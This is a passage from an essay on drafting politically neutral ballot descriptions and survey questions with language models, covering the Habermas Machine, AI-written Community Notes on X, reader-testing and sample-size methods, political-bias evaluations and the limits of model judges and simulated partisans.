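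| What counts as success | The group agrees | Both sides accept the text and may go on disagreeing |

Most of these steps could serve either purpose. A drafter can collect objections privately, generate many candidate drafts, screen them with a model and show people only the best few. Keeping critiques private is particularly useful because it lets a landlord, for example, admit that a tenants' argument is fairly put without his association finding out.

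The voting rule and the model that predicts rankings both have to change, and the model is harder to change. It was trained on what people agree with, but a landlord who disagrees with a sentence about displacement may still think it belongs in the description. The model would need retraining on judgments of fairness. PARETO, which has almost 30,000 ratings from people whose positions on the issues are known, would be an obvious place to start, but its texts are about 150 words long, so a model trained on them might not help with titles.

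In DeepMind's experiments, groups moved closer to agreement after using the Habermas Machine. The gap between the shares of members on either side of a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in the first experiment, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge. This convergence is a success for a mediator, but a pollster should exclude anyone who has taken part in a round of critiques from the survey that follows. Participants are also poor judges of the final text, because they have read several drafts and know what the awkward phrases were meant to fix.

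### Bland compromises and tactical objections

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, objects to calling any of this deliberation. In CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, he argues that democratic discussion depends on people meeting, arguing and coming to respect each other, and that the researchers did not measure whether participants' attitudes to one another changed. He says the machine may find "a linguistic compromise without addressing the underlying tensions" and so create an illusion of consensus. He also worries that people who think AI is neutral will examine its statements less critically.

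Tessler and colleagues (2026) accept that the method lacks the trust and empathy of a face-to-face meeting. They consider it an open question whether people need these to produce a good proposal or to stand by it later. They add that some deliberations are mainly about agreeing on the text of a document. They also report that participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt pressured to adopt a view. They suggest that a human facilitator could edit the machine's drafts before showing them to the group.

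The lack of empathy hardly matters for a ballot description, since nobody expects a ballot to reconcile landlords and tenants, but Sætra's other two points do. The DeepMind participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements, so they may have approved of the statements partly because they assumed it was impartial. A city could test for this by showing the same description to two random groups and telling only one that a model wrote it.

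Linguistic compromise is the more serious risk. Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups might lead to short, bland statements with little content. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Bakker co-wrote, tested for this problem on a website where AI agents write opinions and rank statements for absent users. It compared ten ways of turning the same opinions into one statement. Language models, used in place of human raters, scored how well each statement represented the users and how specific a plan it contained.

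The website's own ranking system produced the most representative statements, but one judge gave them 2.2 out of 5 for specificity and the other gave them 1.5. Statements produced by a single request to "be specific" scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that a text that feels close to everybody has to stay near what they already share, so it tends to become generic. This trade-off between representativeness and specificity is plausible, but their evidence for it is weak. One judge rated the specific statement as more representative of users than a plain summary in 26% of the comparisons it decided consistently, while the other did so in 87%. The study covered ten discussions, and no people rated the statements.

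Before collecting objections, a drafter can guard against blandness by listing the facts that every version must contain. For the rent measure, these would be the 3% limit and the effect of a yes vote. Without the list, a few rounds of complaints could easily reduce the wording to "Amends Chapter 12 of the housing code".

Tactical objections are harder to prevent. The Habermas Machine relies on people stating their opinions sincerely, and Tessler and colleagues expect that some would learn to manipulate it with practice. Participants in their experiments had little to gain from doing so, but a campaign that expects the phrase "price controls" to win votes has an incentive to report that its members find all other wording offensive. Choosing the wording with the highest minimum rating makes this worse, because it rewards harsh ratings. Asking for a reason with every objection would help, because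 a clerk can check a claim about the law but has little way to check a rating of zero.

### AI-written notes on X

X's Community Notes programme is the largest test so far of whether language models can write short texts that opposing sides accept. Its scoring rule favours notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful, and most notes don't meet that standard. Soham De and co-authors, cited by Laprevotte, found that X never shows a note on 91% of the posts for which someone has proposed one.

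De and his co-authors tried to improve on this with Supernotes. A language model uses all the notes people have proposed for a post to write several new ones. Another model then estimates how a simulated jury with varied views would rate each, and the system selects the one with the highest score. Contributors rated these notes as significantly more helpful than the best human-written ones, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). The raters were recruited for a study and did not see the notes on X. The design is very close to the Habermas Machine's, but its target suits neutral wording better, because people can find a note helpful without sharing its author's politics.

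X has accepted notes from AI programs since September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that a single program, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes X displayed in June 2026. They work for SpaceXAI and built the program. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) points out that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. The code is public, but the same company operates both the main AI writer and the scoring rule, and a city should avoid that arrangement.

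The Community Writer uses objections mostly to withdraw notes. X supplies counts of ratings and complaints, such as "missing key points", grouped by the raters' inferred viewpoint. Once a note has three ratings, a statistical model checks these counts every minute and deletes the note if it is unlikely to succeed. The program also tries again after one hour and after three hours if its note on a post has not yet been approved. In June 2026 it submitted revised notes for 1,363 posts and succeeded on 78 (5.7%). Its first attempts succeeded on 8% to 11% of posts, depending on how many users had asked for a note. The program revises only when a first attempt has not succeeded, and those posts are probably harder, so the lower rate doesn't show that revision is useless.

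The best data on how different camps react come from Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. From November 2025 to January 2026, they ran their own AI writer on X, which used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to write notes. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same set of posts. The AI notes averaged 36 words and the human notes 27, so both were much closer in length to a ballot summary than the group statements were.

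| Average rating implied by Li and Bakker's model (0 = not helpful, 1 = helpful) | Human notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neutral raters | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Right-leaning raters | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The simple averages do show an advantage across the political spectrum, as Li and Bakker say, but in this model almost all of the gain is among left-leaning and neutral raters, and the gain of 0.01 among right-leaning raters could easily be chance. The gap between left and right was 0.03 for human notes and 0.11 for AI notes. Judged by the rating from the group that liked them least, the AI notes are still slightly better, because no group liked them less than the human notes, but somebody who judged neutrality by the gap alone would prefer the human notes.

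The wording of the AI notes does not seem to explain the gap. Among people who had criticisms, 15% called the AI notes argumentative or biased, compared with 22% for human notes. The sources may explain part of it. Human writers linked more often to other posts on X, while the AI writer far more often cited Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes. Right-leaning raters may trust those outlets less, although Li and Bakker did not test this. If that is the reason, a fairly worded description could still lose one side's approval because of the sources it cites.

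The AI notes' overall advantage is also smaller than it first appears. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time, the AI note was rated higher 15.8% of the time, and the human note was rated higher 13.2% of the time.

Whether X shows AI notes more often than human ones depends on which notes are compared. In Li and Bakker's sample, X showed 13% of AI notes and 18% of human ones, partly because the AI notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) covers all notes over seven months and found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. But AI writers work from lists of posts that users have flagged, and X lets them submit more notes when their earlier ones succeed, so their task differed from that of human writers.

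Neither result shows that the method works on the most partisan subjects. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that, before the November 2026 midterms, the monitoring company NewsGuard found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the false election claims NewsGuard had examined. A note can also be missing because nobody wrote one or too few people rated it, so disagreement between the camps may account for only part of that figure. When the camps don't agree on a note, X can show none, but a city doesn't have that option.

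In other experiments, people met objections earlier, while they were still writing. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* describes one in which pairs of people wrote more helpful notes than individuals did, and politically mixed pairs did better on posts that leaned Republican. In another, with more than 800 participants, people were more likely to write a good note if a language model argued with them about their draft. A clerk could ask a model to object as a tenant and then as a landlord before showing the draft to anyone. This would catch obvious faults with little effort, but it wouldn't show that real tenants or landlords are satisfied.

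### A round of objections to the rent description

Suppose the clerk recruits 20 residents who want to keep the rent limit and 20 who want to end it. She shows them the three-sentence description from the start of this discussion, which states the 3% limit and gives one argument from each side. Each resident privately writes down what they think is wrong with it. Here are four invented objections and a reasonable response to each.

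| Objection | Who makes it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The limit applies even when owners' costs rise faster than 3%. | Residents who want to end it | Check the law and, if this is right, add it to the opening facts. |
| New buildings are exempt, so the limit can't discourage construction. | Residents who want to keep it | Check the law and add the exemption, but leave the conclusion to their argument. |
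| "Could not afford to stay" sounds like a guess. | Residents who want to keep it | Let them replace the sentence with a stronger one of the same length. |
| The tenants' argument is wrong and should come out. | Residents who want to end it | Keep the argument, unless it misstates a fact that the city can check. |

Under these responses, each side controls the wording of its own case but not its opponents'. Both sides can challenge the opening facts. Without this division, landlords and tenants could each weaken the other's argument one reasonable-sounding edit at a time.

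The clerk can then give the model the draft, the legal text and the objections, and write:

> Revise the description using the objections below. Correct any statement that conflicts with the legal text. Change a side's argument only in response to objections from that side. Keep the 3% limit and the effect of a yes vote. Stay within 120 words. List every objection you did not follow and give the reason.

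The list of rejected objections lets the clerk overrule the model and gives her something to show a judge if one side sues. She should also have the model produce several revisions, as the Habermas Machine does, because some will address a complaint clumsily.

She should also keep the original draft as a candidate, because people in the DeepMind experiments still preferred the initial statement about a third of the time. New readers from both sides can rate the original and the revisions without knowing which is which. Another round may be worthwhile if the best revision raises the lower of the two sides' scores by more than the margin of error. Otherwise, she can stop. Announcing a limit of two or three rounds in advance would keep a campaign of objections from delaying the text indefinitely.

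A lack of complaints is not a good reason to stop revising. On the website that Low and colleagues studied, users could at any time correct what an AI agent had written in their name, but only 8 of 91 did. The clerk has to ask people for a rating, including those who had nothing to say about the draft.

Ballot titles need a different kind of round, because three of the four responses in the table add or replace whole phrases. The clerk can instead give each side several complete titles and ask which words it objects to and why. She can then drop any title that draws a sound objection from either side and have both sides rate the rest.

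## Testing a draft before it is used

The 40 residents who objected to the rent description are the wrong people to judge whether the revised version is ready to print, because they have read too many drafts and are too small a group to measure anything precisely. The clerk needs a much larger group of new readers from both sides.

### Setting up the test

The method that Stray and his co-authors used for PARETO needs only small changes to work for a single text. The clerk should ask for readers' positions before showing them the draft, as that study did. Otherwise a persuasive draft might change their positions, and the clerk would be grouping readers partly by the effect of the text they were rating. But someone who has just said she wants to keep the rent limit may read the draft in a more partisan way than she would in a voting booth. The clerk could reduce this risk by asking for positions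 a week earlier, in a survey that also covers other local matters.

Each resident should then read only one version, laid out as it will appear in the voter guide, because voters will see only one. People judge wording differently when they see two versions together. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026), a model softened the language of ten opinion headlines from the liberal broadcaster MSNBC. A hundred Republicans and conservatives who saw the versions side by side rated the softened ones slightly less biased against conservatives (59.4 compared with 63.1 on a scale from 0 to 100). But 176 Republicans who saw only one version of each headline did not rate the softened ones significantly less biased.

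The page should not show who wrote the draft, or the ratings will mix opinions of the wording with opinions of its author, whether a clerk, a campaign or AI. Readers then rate how much they agree with a few statements, shown in random order. PARETO had five about the text: the reader approves of it, it is fair, it includes the reader's view, it summarises the issue well, and it is biased against the reader's view. The last is worded in the opposite direction so that anyone who agrees with all five contradicts themselves.

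Stray and his co-authors found moderate to strong correlations among the answers to all the statements, as earlier researchers had when they asked people about the accuracy, fairness and completeness of news. Someone who dislikes a text tends to rate it low on everything. A low rating for "includes my view" doesn't prove that the draft left the reader's view out, so the clerk should read the comments before adding a sentence.

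She also has to make sure that her readers are real, because people who take paid surveys can have a chatbot fill them in. PARETO required a comment of at least 60 characters on every answer and removed 51 people, mostly after checks for missing, duplicated or off-topic comments. A campaign might also send its supporters to a city's survey, so the city should invite randomly chosen voters instead of publishing a link.

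### What a "fair" rating shows

Answers to the question "Is this text fair?" are easy to misread. In PARETO, people approved of an answer that argued their own side somewhat more than of a balanced one. When they were asked whether the answer was fair, the difference almost disappeared, and average agreement fell by 2% or less. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* presents this as a sign that little is lost by balancing an answer. It also means that people found an argument for their own side that left out the other side's case about as fair as a text that gave both.

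Some participants may have taken "fair" to mean "reasonable". Others may not have noticed that a draft left out an argument they don't believe. In either case, ratings from one side can't reveal a slant in its favour. Suppose 72% of residents who want to end the rent limit call a landlords' draft fair, and 71% say the same of a balanced draft. Those figures don't show which draft is one-sided. If 45% of residents who want to keep the limit call the landlords' draft fair and 70% call the balanced draft fair, the slant is obvious. A city whose staff all hold the same view of rents could easily approve a draft slanted towards that view in good faith.

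Participants were also more willing to call an answer fair than to say they approved of it, and they were least willing to say they trusted the AI. A city could therefore make any draft look better by reporting only the fairness rating. It should announce before the test which question will decide whether the draft is used, and approval is a stricter standard than fairness.

### How many people to ask

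The number of readers depends on whether the clerk wants to detect a gap between the sides or to show that there is no gap worth worrying about. Let p be the share of readers who approve, and d the smallest gap she wants to be able to detect. The number of people she needs on each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real gap of size d. With approval near 65% and a gap of 5 points, n is 7.85 × 0.455 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,430.

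If this test finds no significant gap, that doesn't show that the sides agree. With only 100 people on each side, the margin of error on the gap is 13 points, so a badly slanted draft could pass. To show that the sides are close, the clerk has to choose the largest gap she would tolerate, m, and check that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −m and +m. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. If the true gap is zero, it needs

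n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ m²

people on each side for the same 80% chance of success. For a tolerance of 5 points, that is about 1,560. The number rises quickly if the true gap is small but not zero, because the estimate then has less room to vary before it crosses the limit.

| Aim, with approval near 65% and 80% power | People per side |
|---|---|
| Detect a 5-point gap | 1,430 |
| Show the gap is within 5 points, if it is really 0 | 1,560 |
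| Show the gap is within 5 points, if it is really 2 | 3,130 |
| Show the gap is within 10 points, if it is really 0 | 390 |

Comparing average approval scores takes fewer people than comparing percentages. If the scores on each side have a standard deviation of 0.3, about 620 people per side would be enough to show that the gap between the two averages is within 0.05. The reduction in sample size is smaller if readers are sharply divided, because the standard deviation is then larger.

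Paying 3,120 people $3 each, the higher of the two rates in PARETO, would cost about $9,400. Finding them may be harder. If only 10% of residents want to end the limit, the clerk would have to reach 15,600 residents to find 1,560 who do. A small town can't reach that many, and would have to accept a tolerance of 10 points or more.

She doesn't need the full number of readers for every draft. With 200 people per side reading each one, the margin on a side's average score is about 0.04, which is small enough to rule out the clearly worse drafts. She should then test the best draft on new readers, because chance usually raises the winning score in a small test a little. She should also check the level of approval, since a draft that only 30% of each side approve of would still pass the equivalence test.

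### How AI companies measure political bias

AI companies need to judge far more text than any panel of readers could, so they use language models, called model judges, to rate it. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method called Paired Prompts. The company sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political positions, such as one to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and another to argue for Republican healthcare policy. It used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and the tasks included essays, stories and jokes.

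Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the replies on whether the model helped both sides equally well, with similar depth and evidence ("even-handedness"), whether it acknowledged counterarguments ("opposing perspectives"), and whether it refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Anthropic's own two models on 95% and 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%.

OpenAI tests single answers. It wrote about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers and penalised them for dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, or refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models did about 30% better.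 Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. Charged liberal questions led to worse scores than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is little help in estimating how often a political summary is slanted.

These evaluations are useful for tracking a model across versions, but treating opposing requests equally doesn't guarantee that readers will accept a draft. Anthropic's Paired Prompts test gives each side its own text and never tests a single description that both sides have to read. A model could write equally excellent essays for landlords and tenants and still produce a description of the measure that tenants reject. Anthropic says that Claude should be able to pass the ideological Turing test by describing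 each side's views in ways that side would recognise. In Caplan's version of that test, people who hold the view are the judges, whereas Claude is the judge in Anthropic's evaluation.

A drafter can still use the method earlier, by having a model argue each side before it writes the description and then comparing the two arguments for depth and evidence. If the landlords' case is weak at that stage, the landlords' paragraph in the final text will probably be weak too.

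### How the language of the request shifts neutrality

Both companies worked mainly with American politics in English. A city that prints its voter guide in several languages can't assume that a model is equally neutral in all of them. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested this by having 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic in each language, each model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request, about 74,000 in total.

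The researchers converted every passage into numbers that represent its meaning. For each combination of language, topic and language model, they fitted a simple statistical model that separates the passages for and against, and used it to place the neutral passages on a line between the two. The average position of the neutral passages is the "neutral point". They then calculated how much each of the three factors contributed to the differences between neutral points. Effects involving language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, and effects involving the language model for 12%.

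No language had a general lean that a drafter could correct. Chinese and Portuguese were far apart on public transport, in the same direction for all 11 models, but the gap narrowed or reversed on other topics. Switching to another company's model would not solve the problem, because the models shared much of the pattern. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61.

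The neutral point is a limited measure of neutrality because each model supplies its own endpoints. If a model writes a milder case against immigration in Thai than in English, the Thai neutral point can move even if the neutral passages mean the same thing. Amayuelas and colleagues also used only one translation of their prompts per language, so they can't fully separate the effect of a language from that of the translation's wording. Replacing a phrase with a synonym, such as "about" with "regarding", moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model.

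The wording of the request accounted for most of the variation: 88% of it was between passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic, from differently worded prompts. That share barely changed when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' choice of words. Systematic differences between models, languages and topics made up only 12%. A good average for a model is therefore weak evidence that any one draft is neutral, which is a strong reason to test the text itself.

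For a Spanish edition of the voter guide, it is probably safer to translate the English description that both sides have accepted than to ask a model for a new one. Spanish-speaking readers from both sides should then rate the translation, because a word that is harmless in one language can be loaded in another. The study used only articles, reports and similar passages, so the size of the effect on a single sentence is unknown.

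### Whether model judges can replace readers

Model judges often agree with one another. In Anthropic's evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with another Claude model on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But judges trained on much the same writing can share the same mistakes. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three judges gave a clearly left-leaning text an average score of 50, a clearly right-leaning one −62, and a deliberately balanced one 15.5, with very little disagreement. Their agreement doesn't show whether the balanced text leaned slightly left, which is possible with only one example, or all three judges put the centre in the wrong place.

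Judges can also disagree about what counts as equal help. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply only said that the issue was complex, while Claude failed them. Amayuelas and colleagues found a similar disagreement when they applied Anthropic's method to their own texts. A Gemini judge rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed, while GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2% even-handed. The researchers examined 12 of the disputed pairs by hand and agreed with Gemini on 11. In some of these pairs, the model had listed the arguments that the user asked for and then rebutted each one. A third judge, from Cohere, rated its own texts 12.9 points more even-handed than the other two judges did, so the model that wrote a draft should not also grade it.

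How well judges match people depends on the question. They are good at telling which way a text leans. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), the scores from three commercial models accounted for 82% to 84% of the variation in human ratings of partisanship across 250 news segments. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.85 between the median of three judges and the consensus of human raters on 200 texts, though about a fifth of the ratings did not fall on the same side of neutral. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.63 on a deliberately difficult set of 100 texts. Judges also vary in strictness. Those in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) all found more bias in Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, but differed substantially over how much.

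Language models do much worse at predicting whether someone will accept a text. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 Americans each wrote an opinion on a public question and then rated a summary of other people's opinions for neutrality, informativeness, how well it represented their view and how suitable it was for policymaking. Models given the same material and instructions never correlated above 0.4 with the human ratings. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because one person's rating depends partly on mood. But a much smaller model trained on the human ratings reached a correlation of about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model in the same comparison.

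The trained judge was more reliable on averages than on single texts. It ranked five summary-writing models for neutrality in the same order as people did, except that two adjacent models were swapped. A judge like this might help a city choose between models or instructions after trying each on many texts, but it would be much less reliable for deciding whether to print a particular description.

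The instructions given to a judge also determine what a test measures. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that asked a judge whether a user would feel that the entire response represented her view. The researchers changed the question to whether the response included her perspective, because their models presented several perspectives in each response. A landlord whose case fills half of the rent description would answer no to the original question and yes to the revised one.

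### Simulated partisans

A drafter can tell a model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a 60-year-old landlord who distrusts the city, instead of asking it for a verdict. Feroz and Kunst compared simulated partisans with real ones, using text about as short as a ballot summary. For the test of softened headlines, they gave OpenAI's o3-mini the age, gender, race and attitudes of each of the 176 Republicans and had it rate the same versions.

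Simulated Republicans rated the softened headlines 0.44 points less biased on a seven-point scale. Among real Republicans the drop was 0.09 points, with a confidence interval from a drop of 0.22 to a rise of 0.04. Simulated readers, but not real ones, also found the softened headlines more trustworthy and more complete. Simulations with five other OpenAI models, including GPT-5, were wrong in the same way. The model had changed "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act" to "Trump's new criticism", but the headline still accused him of permitting discrimination, and Republicans were apparently reacting to that accusation.

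In a second experiment, letting the model rephrase whole sentences did raise conservatives' trust in the headlines without putting liberals off. Three of the six models wrongly predicted that liberals would object, and all six wrongly predicted that the strongest partisans would respond most. The instructions for this version specified "a conservative communication style", so the result shows more about winning over one side than about writing neutrally. It does suggest that revising a sentence's claim works better than choosing milder synonyms.

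Studies of simulated survey respondents give other reasons for caution. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two models the characteristics of real Americans and compared the models' answers with those people's own World Values Survey answers. Adding the personal details did not clearly improve the match overall and often made it worse, with the largest distortions on a few questions and among underrepresented groups. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) found that explicit partisan labels exaggerate parts of a simulated person's political behaviour. A model that receives only the label "landlord" may therefore object to things that few real landlords mind. However, the first study to try the method did reproduce broad patterns in American political surveys, according to *When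 Synthetic Users Fail* (2026).

Stray and his co-authors suggest building simulated readers and checking them against PARETO's real ratings. This would be worth trying for texts of about 150 words, with part of the data held back for the check. For now, drafters can use a simulated tenant or landlord to find possible objections, but they should not count its ratings as votes.

### What readers' approval can miss

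Even a well-run test with real readers can approve a bad text, such as the vague "Amends Chapter 12 of the housing code". To catch this, the clerk can have one random group read the description and another read nothing, then ask both, "If the measure passes, could a landlord raise a tenant's rent by 8% next year?" The choices are yes, no and not sure. If the readers do no better than the other group, the draft has failed, however popular it is. About 390 people per group is enough to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in correct answers. She should check each side's results separately, in case the text is clear only to people who already know housing law.

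Readers can't object to an error that both sides believe. If the real limit is 3% or the rate of inflation, whichever is lower, but everyone in the city remembers only the 3%, a description that repeats the mistake could get excellent ratings. In PARETO, only 4% of people who disliked a balanced response complained of false statements. The answers may have contained few errors, or readers may have missed them. Someone therefore has to compare every factual sentence with the ordinance and the budget estimate, and check the list of essential facts for omissions. They should repeat both checks after the last revision, since rewording can change a fact by accident. Feroz and Kunst instructed their model to preserve the facts when softening headlines, but in 24% of comparisons, Republican and conservative readers thought a factual claim had changed.

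Detecting false balance takes a reviewer who knows the evidence. If landlords predict that repeal will double construction and tenants predict that it will double evictions, a text that gives both forecasts equal space may please everyone even if both are baseless. Among the people who disliked a balanced response in PARETO, 10% complained that it treated unequal positions as equal, compared with 6% for default responses. Some of them may have been annoyed to see the other side's case, so a complaint alone doesn't prove false balance. The clerk can ask housing economists to mark each forecast as well supported, disputed or unsupported, without asking them which side should win. A side whose forecast is unsupported can then replace it with a better argument.

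Some low ratings are tactical. To detect them, the clerk can compare advocates' ratings with those of randomly chosen voters on the same side, who have less to gain. If 15% of the landlords' association approve of the draft, compared with 64% of other residents who want to end the limit, she has reason to suspect tactics. She still shouldn't ignore the association, because its members may have noticed a legal problem that ordinary voters missed. She can ask the association to identify the fault and then check it, and use the voters' ratings to settle questions of tone.

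### Telling readers that a model wrote the text

The main test hides the author, but voters may learn from the city or a newspaper that a model drafted the description. Some will then trust it less, and others may trust it more because they think a machine has no stake in rents.

There is little direct evidence on how large either effect would be. PARETO's participants knew that they were reading AI text, though not which model had written it. Among those who disliked a balanced response, 16% expressed a general distrust of AI. Nobody read the same text without knowing that AI had written it, so the study can't show how much this knowledge lowered the ratings. The two sides gave the balanced response almost equal scores on average, which is weak evidence that distrust of AI did not lower one side's ratings much more than the other's.

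*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers less direct evidence. People and AI agents described the same abstract shape to anonymous partners over 40 rounds, and groups gradually settled on common descriptions. People were at first reluctant to adopt phrases from partners they took to be AI, but they did so as those phrases became common in the group. This suggests that a label might provoke resistance that fades with familiarity. But agreeing on a name for a shape has no political stakes, and a voter reads a ballot description only once.

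The clerk can measure the label's effect by adding a sentence such as "A language model drafted this description, and the city clerk checked and approved it" to a random half of the copies. The other copies should not mention an author, because falsely claiming that a person wrote the description would be dishonest. To detect a 5-point effect on one side, she needs about 1,430 people from that side for each version. To test whether the label makes one side drop 5 points more than the other, she needs about 2,860 people in each of the four groups, or about 11,400 altogether. Few cities could afford that, so a state or a university would be better placed to run the experiment once for many kinds of text.

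If the city plans to disclose the model's role, it should judge the draft by the ratings from readers who saw the label. If the label causes a large drop in one side's ratings, the drop would be hard to fix by rewording, because the readers who saw no label had accepted the same words. The city could instead have a person write the description and use the model only to collect and sort objections. If the city didn't disclose the model's role, the higher rating would last only until the losing side found out.

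## Writing and checking survey questions

A survey question has less room for balance than an issue description because it usually has to fit the whole dispute into one sentence and a few answer choices. Pollsters have worked on this problem for decades. A drafter can give a language model the pollsters' rules, then check its drafts the way pollsters check their own.

### Rules that reduce slant

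Many survey writers avoid asking people whether they agree with a statement, because some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read, out of politeness or because it takes less thought. Suppose 10% of a city's residents do this and the rest are evenly split on whether to keep its rent limit. Then 55% will agree that "the city should end its limit on rent increases", and 55% will also agree that the city should keep it. A pollster who asks about only one of these statements will report a majority that doesn't exist. Asking "Do you favour or oppose ending the limit?" avoids the problem by naming both answers.

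The answer choices need to be balanced too. A scale of "strongly favour, favour, somewhat favour, oppose" has three choices in favour and one against. People may also pick an answer because it comes first, so online surveys often reverse the list for a random half of respondents. With a "not sure" choice, people without an opinion don't have to make one up.

A question should also ask only one thing. "Do you favour ending the rent limit to encourage new housing?" asks whether the respondent supports repeal and whether she thinks it would encourage new housing. Someone who supports repeal because she thinks the limit is unfair to owners, but expects no new housing, can't answer accurately. The question also includes the landlords' main argument but not the tenants'. If the pollster wants to include arguments, she should give one from each side, at about the same length, and randomize their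 order.

These rules cover the form of a question but not whether "limit", "cap" or "protection" is the fair word, so pollsters also ask other people to review their drafts.

### Expert reviews, interviews and bipartisan pairs

In an expert review, experienced survey writers list a draft's problems, often using a checklist. They disagree a good deal. In *Survey question evaluation at scale*, Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues (2026) had three experts apply the same checklist of 27 yes-or-no decisions to 30 draft questions. One expert found an average of 7.3 problems per question and another found 11.3.

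In a cognitive interview, an interviewer asks a few people to answer the draft question and explain what they thought it meant. A tenant might say she took "ending the limit" to mean lowering it. This works well for finding misunderstandings, but it can miss slant, since people may understand a loaded word and still be swayed by it. Recruiting people from both sides helps, because a landlord will probably mention a phrase that annoys him.

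On some polls, a Democratic and a Republican pollster work on the same questionnaire. The Republican strategist Ed Goeas of the Tarrance Group and the Democratic strategist Celinda Lake of Lake Research Partners together produced a national survey of registered voters, according to Georgetown University's page *GU Politics' Battleground Poll*. The poll included analysis from both strategists and had been running for nearly thirty years by early 2021.

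Two pollsters from rival parties who run a survey together have to agree on one set of questions before the interviews start, so either can object to a phrase that helps the other's party. They have spent their careers choosing words for rival campaigns, so they are well placed to notice such phrases. They also have a reason to be honest, because a campaign that pays for a slanted poll will misjudge its own support.

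But a bipartisan pair is only two people, and they represent parties rather than the sides of a particular dispute. Both are also professionals who follow politics closely, so they may not notice when ordinary respondents don't know a term.

### How well models find flaws

In *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement*, Metheney and Yehle (2025) tested what feedback an ordinary ChatGPT user would get on a survey question. They took 262 questions from Gallup's survey of employees, the World Values Survey and a survey on local governance. They gave each question to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with no persona, with the persona of a survey design expert and with that of a linguist. They asked the models for up to five features that could make respondents interpret the question differently. Human coders then sorted the models' comments into 11 kinds of problem, including leading or biased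 wording.

| Estimated share of questions flagged as leading or biased | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 6% | 21% |
| Survey design expert | 10% | 25% |
| Linguist | 5% | 20% |

These estimates come from a regression that assumes each persona has the same effect on both models. The difference between the models was statistically significant, but the differences between personas were not.

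GPT-4's higher rate is not necessarily an improvement, because GPT-4 was more likely than GPT-3.5 to flag leading wording where Metheney, checking the questions herself, saw none. Some of its flags probably reflected a sound rule, though. Together, the two models flagged World Values Survey questions as leading 15 percentage points more often than the local governance questions. Metheney and Yehle attribute this to the survey's frequent questions about whether people agree with statements such as "The only acceptable religion is my religion."

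The rates are weak evidence about current models, because the researchers collected the replies between September and December 2023. They also cover only what the models brought up unprompted, since the request asked about differing interpretations and did not mention bias. A model that failed to flag a loaded word might have found it if asked to look for bias.

Roberts and colleagues ran a newer test on 118 questions that graduate students had written for a course. Using the same 27-part checklist, GPT-4 found 3.5 problems per question in September 2025. The students had found 6.3 in their own questions, and the lead expert found 12.1. In May 2026 the researchers gave 30 of the questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude found 62% of the potentially biasing problems that the lead expert had identified, compared with 21% for GPT-4. The expert is an imperfect standard, since she found more problems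 than her two colleagues did, but the gap between the models is large.

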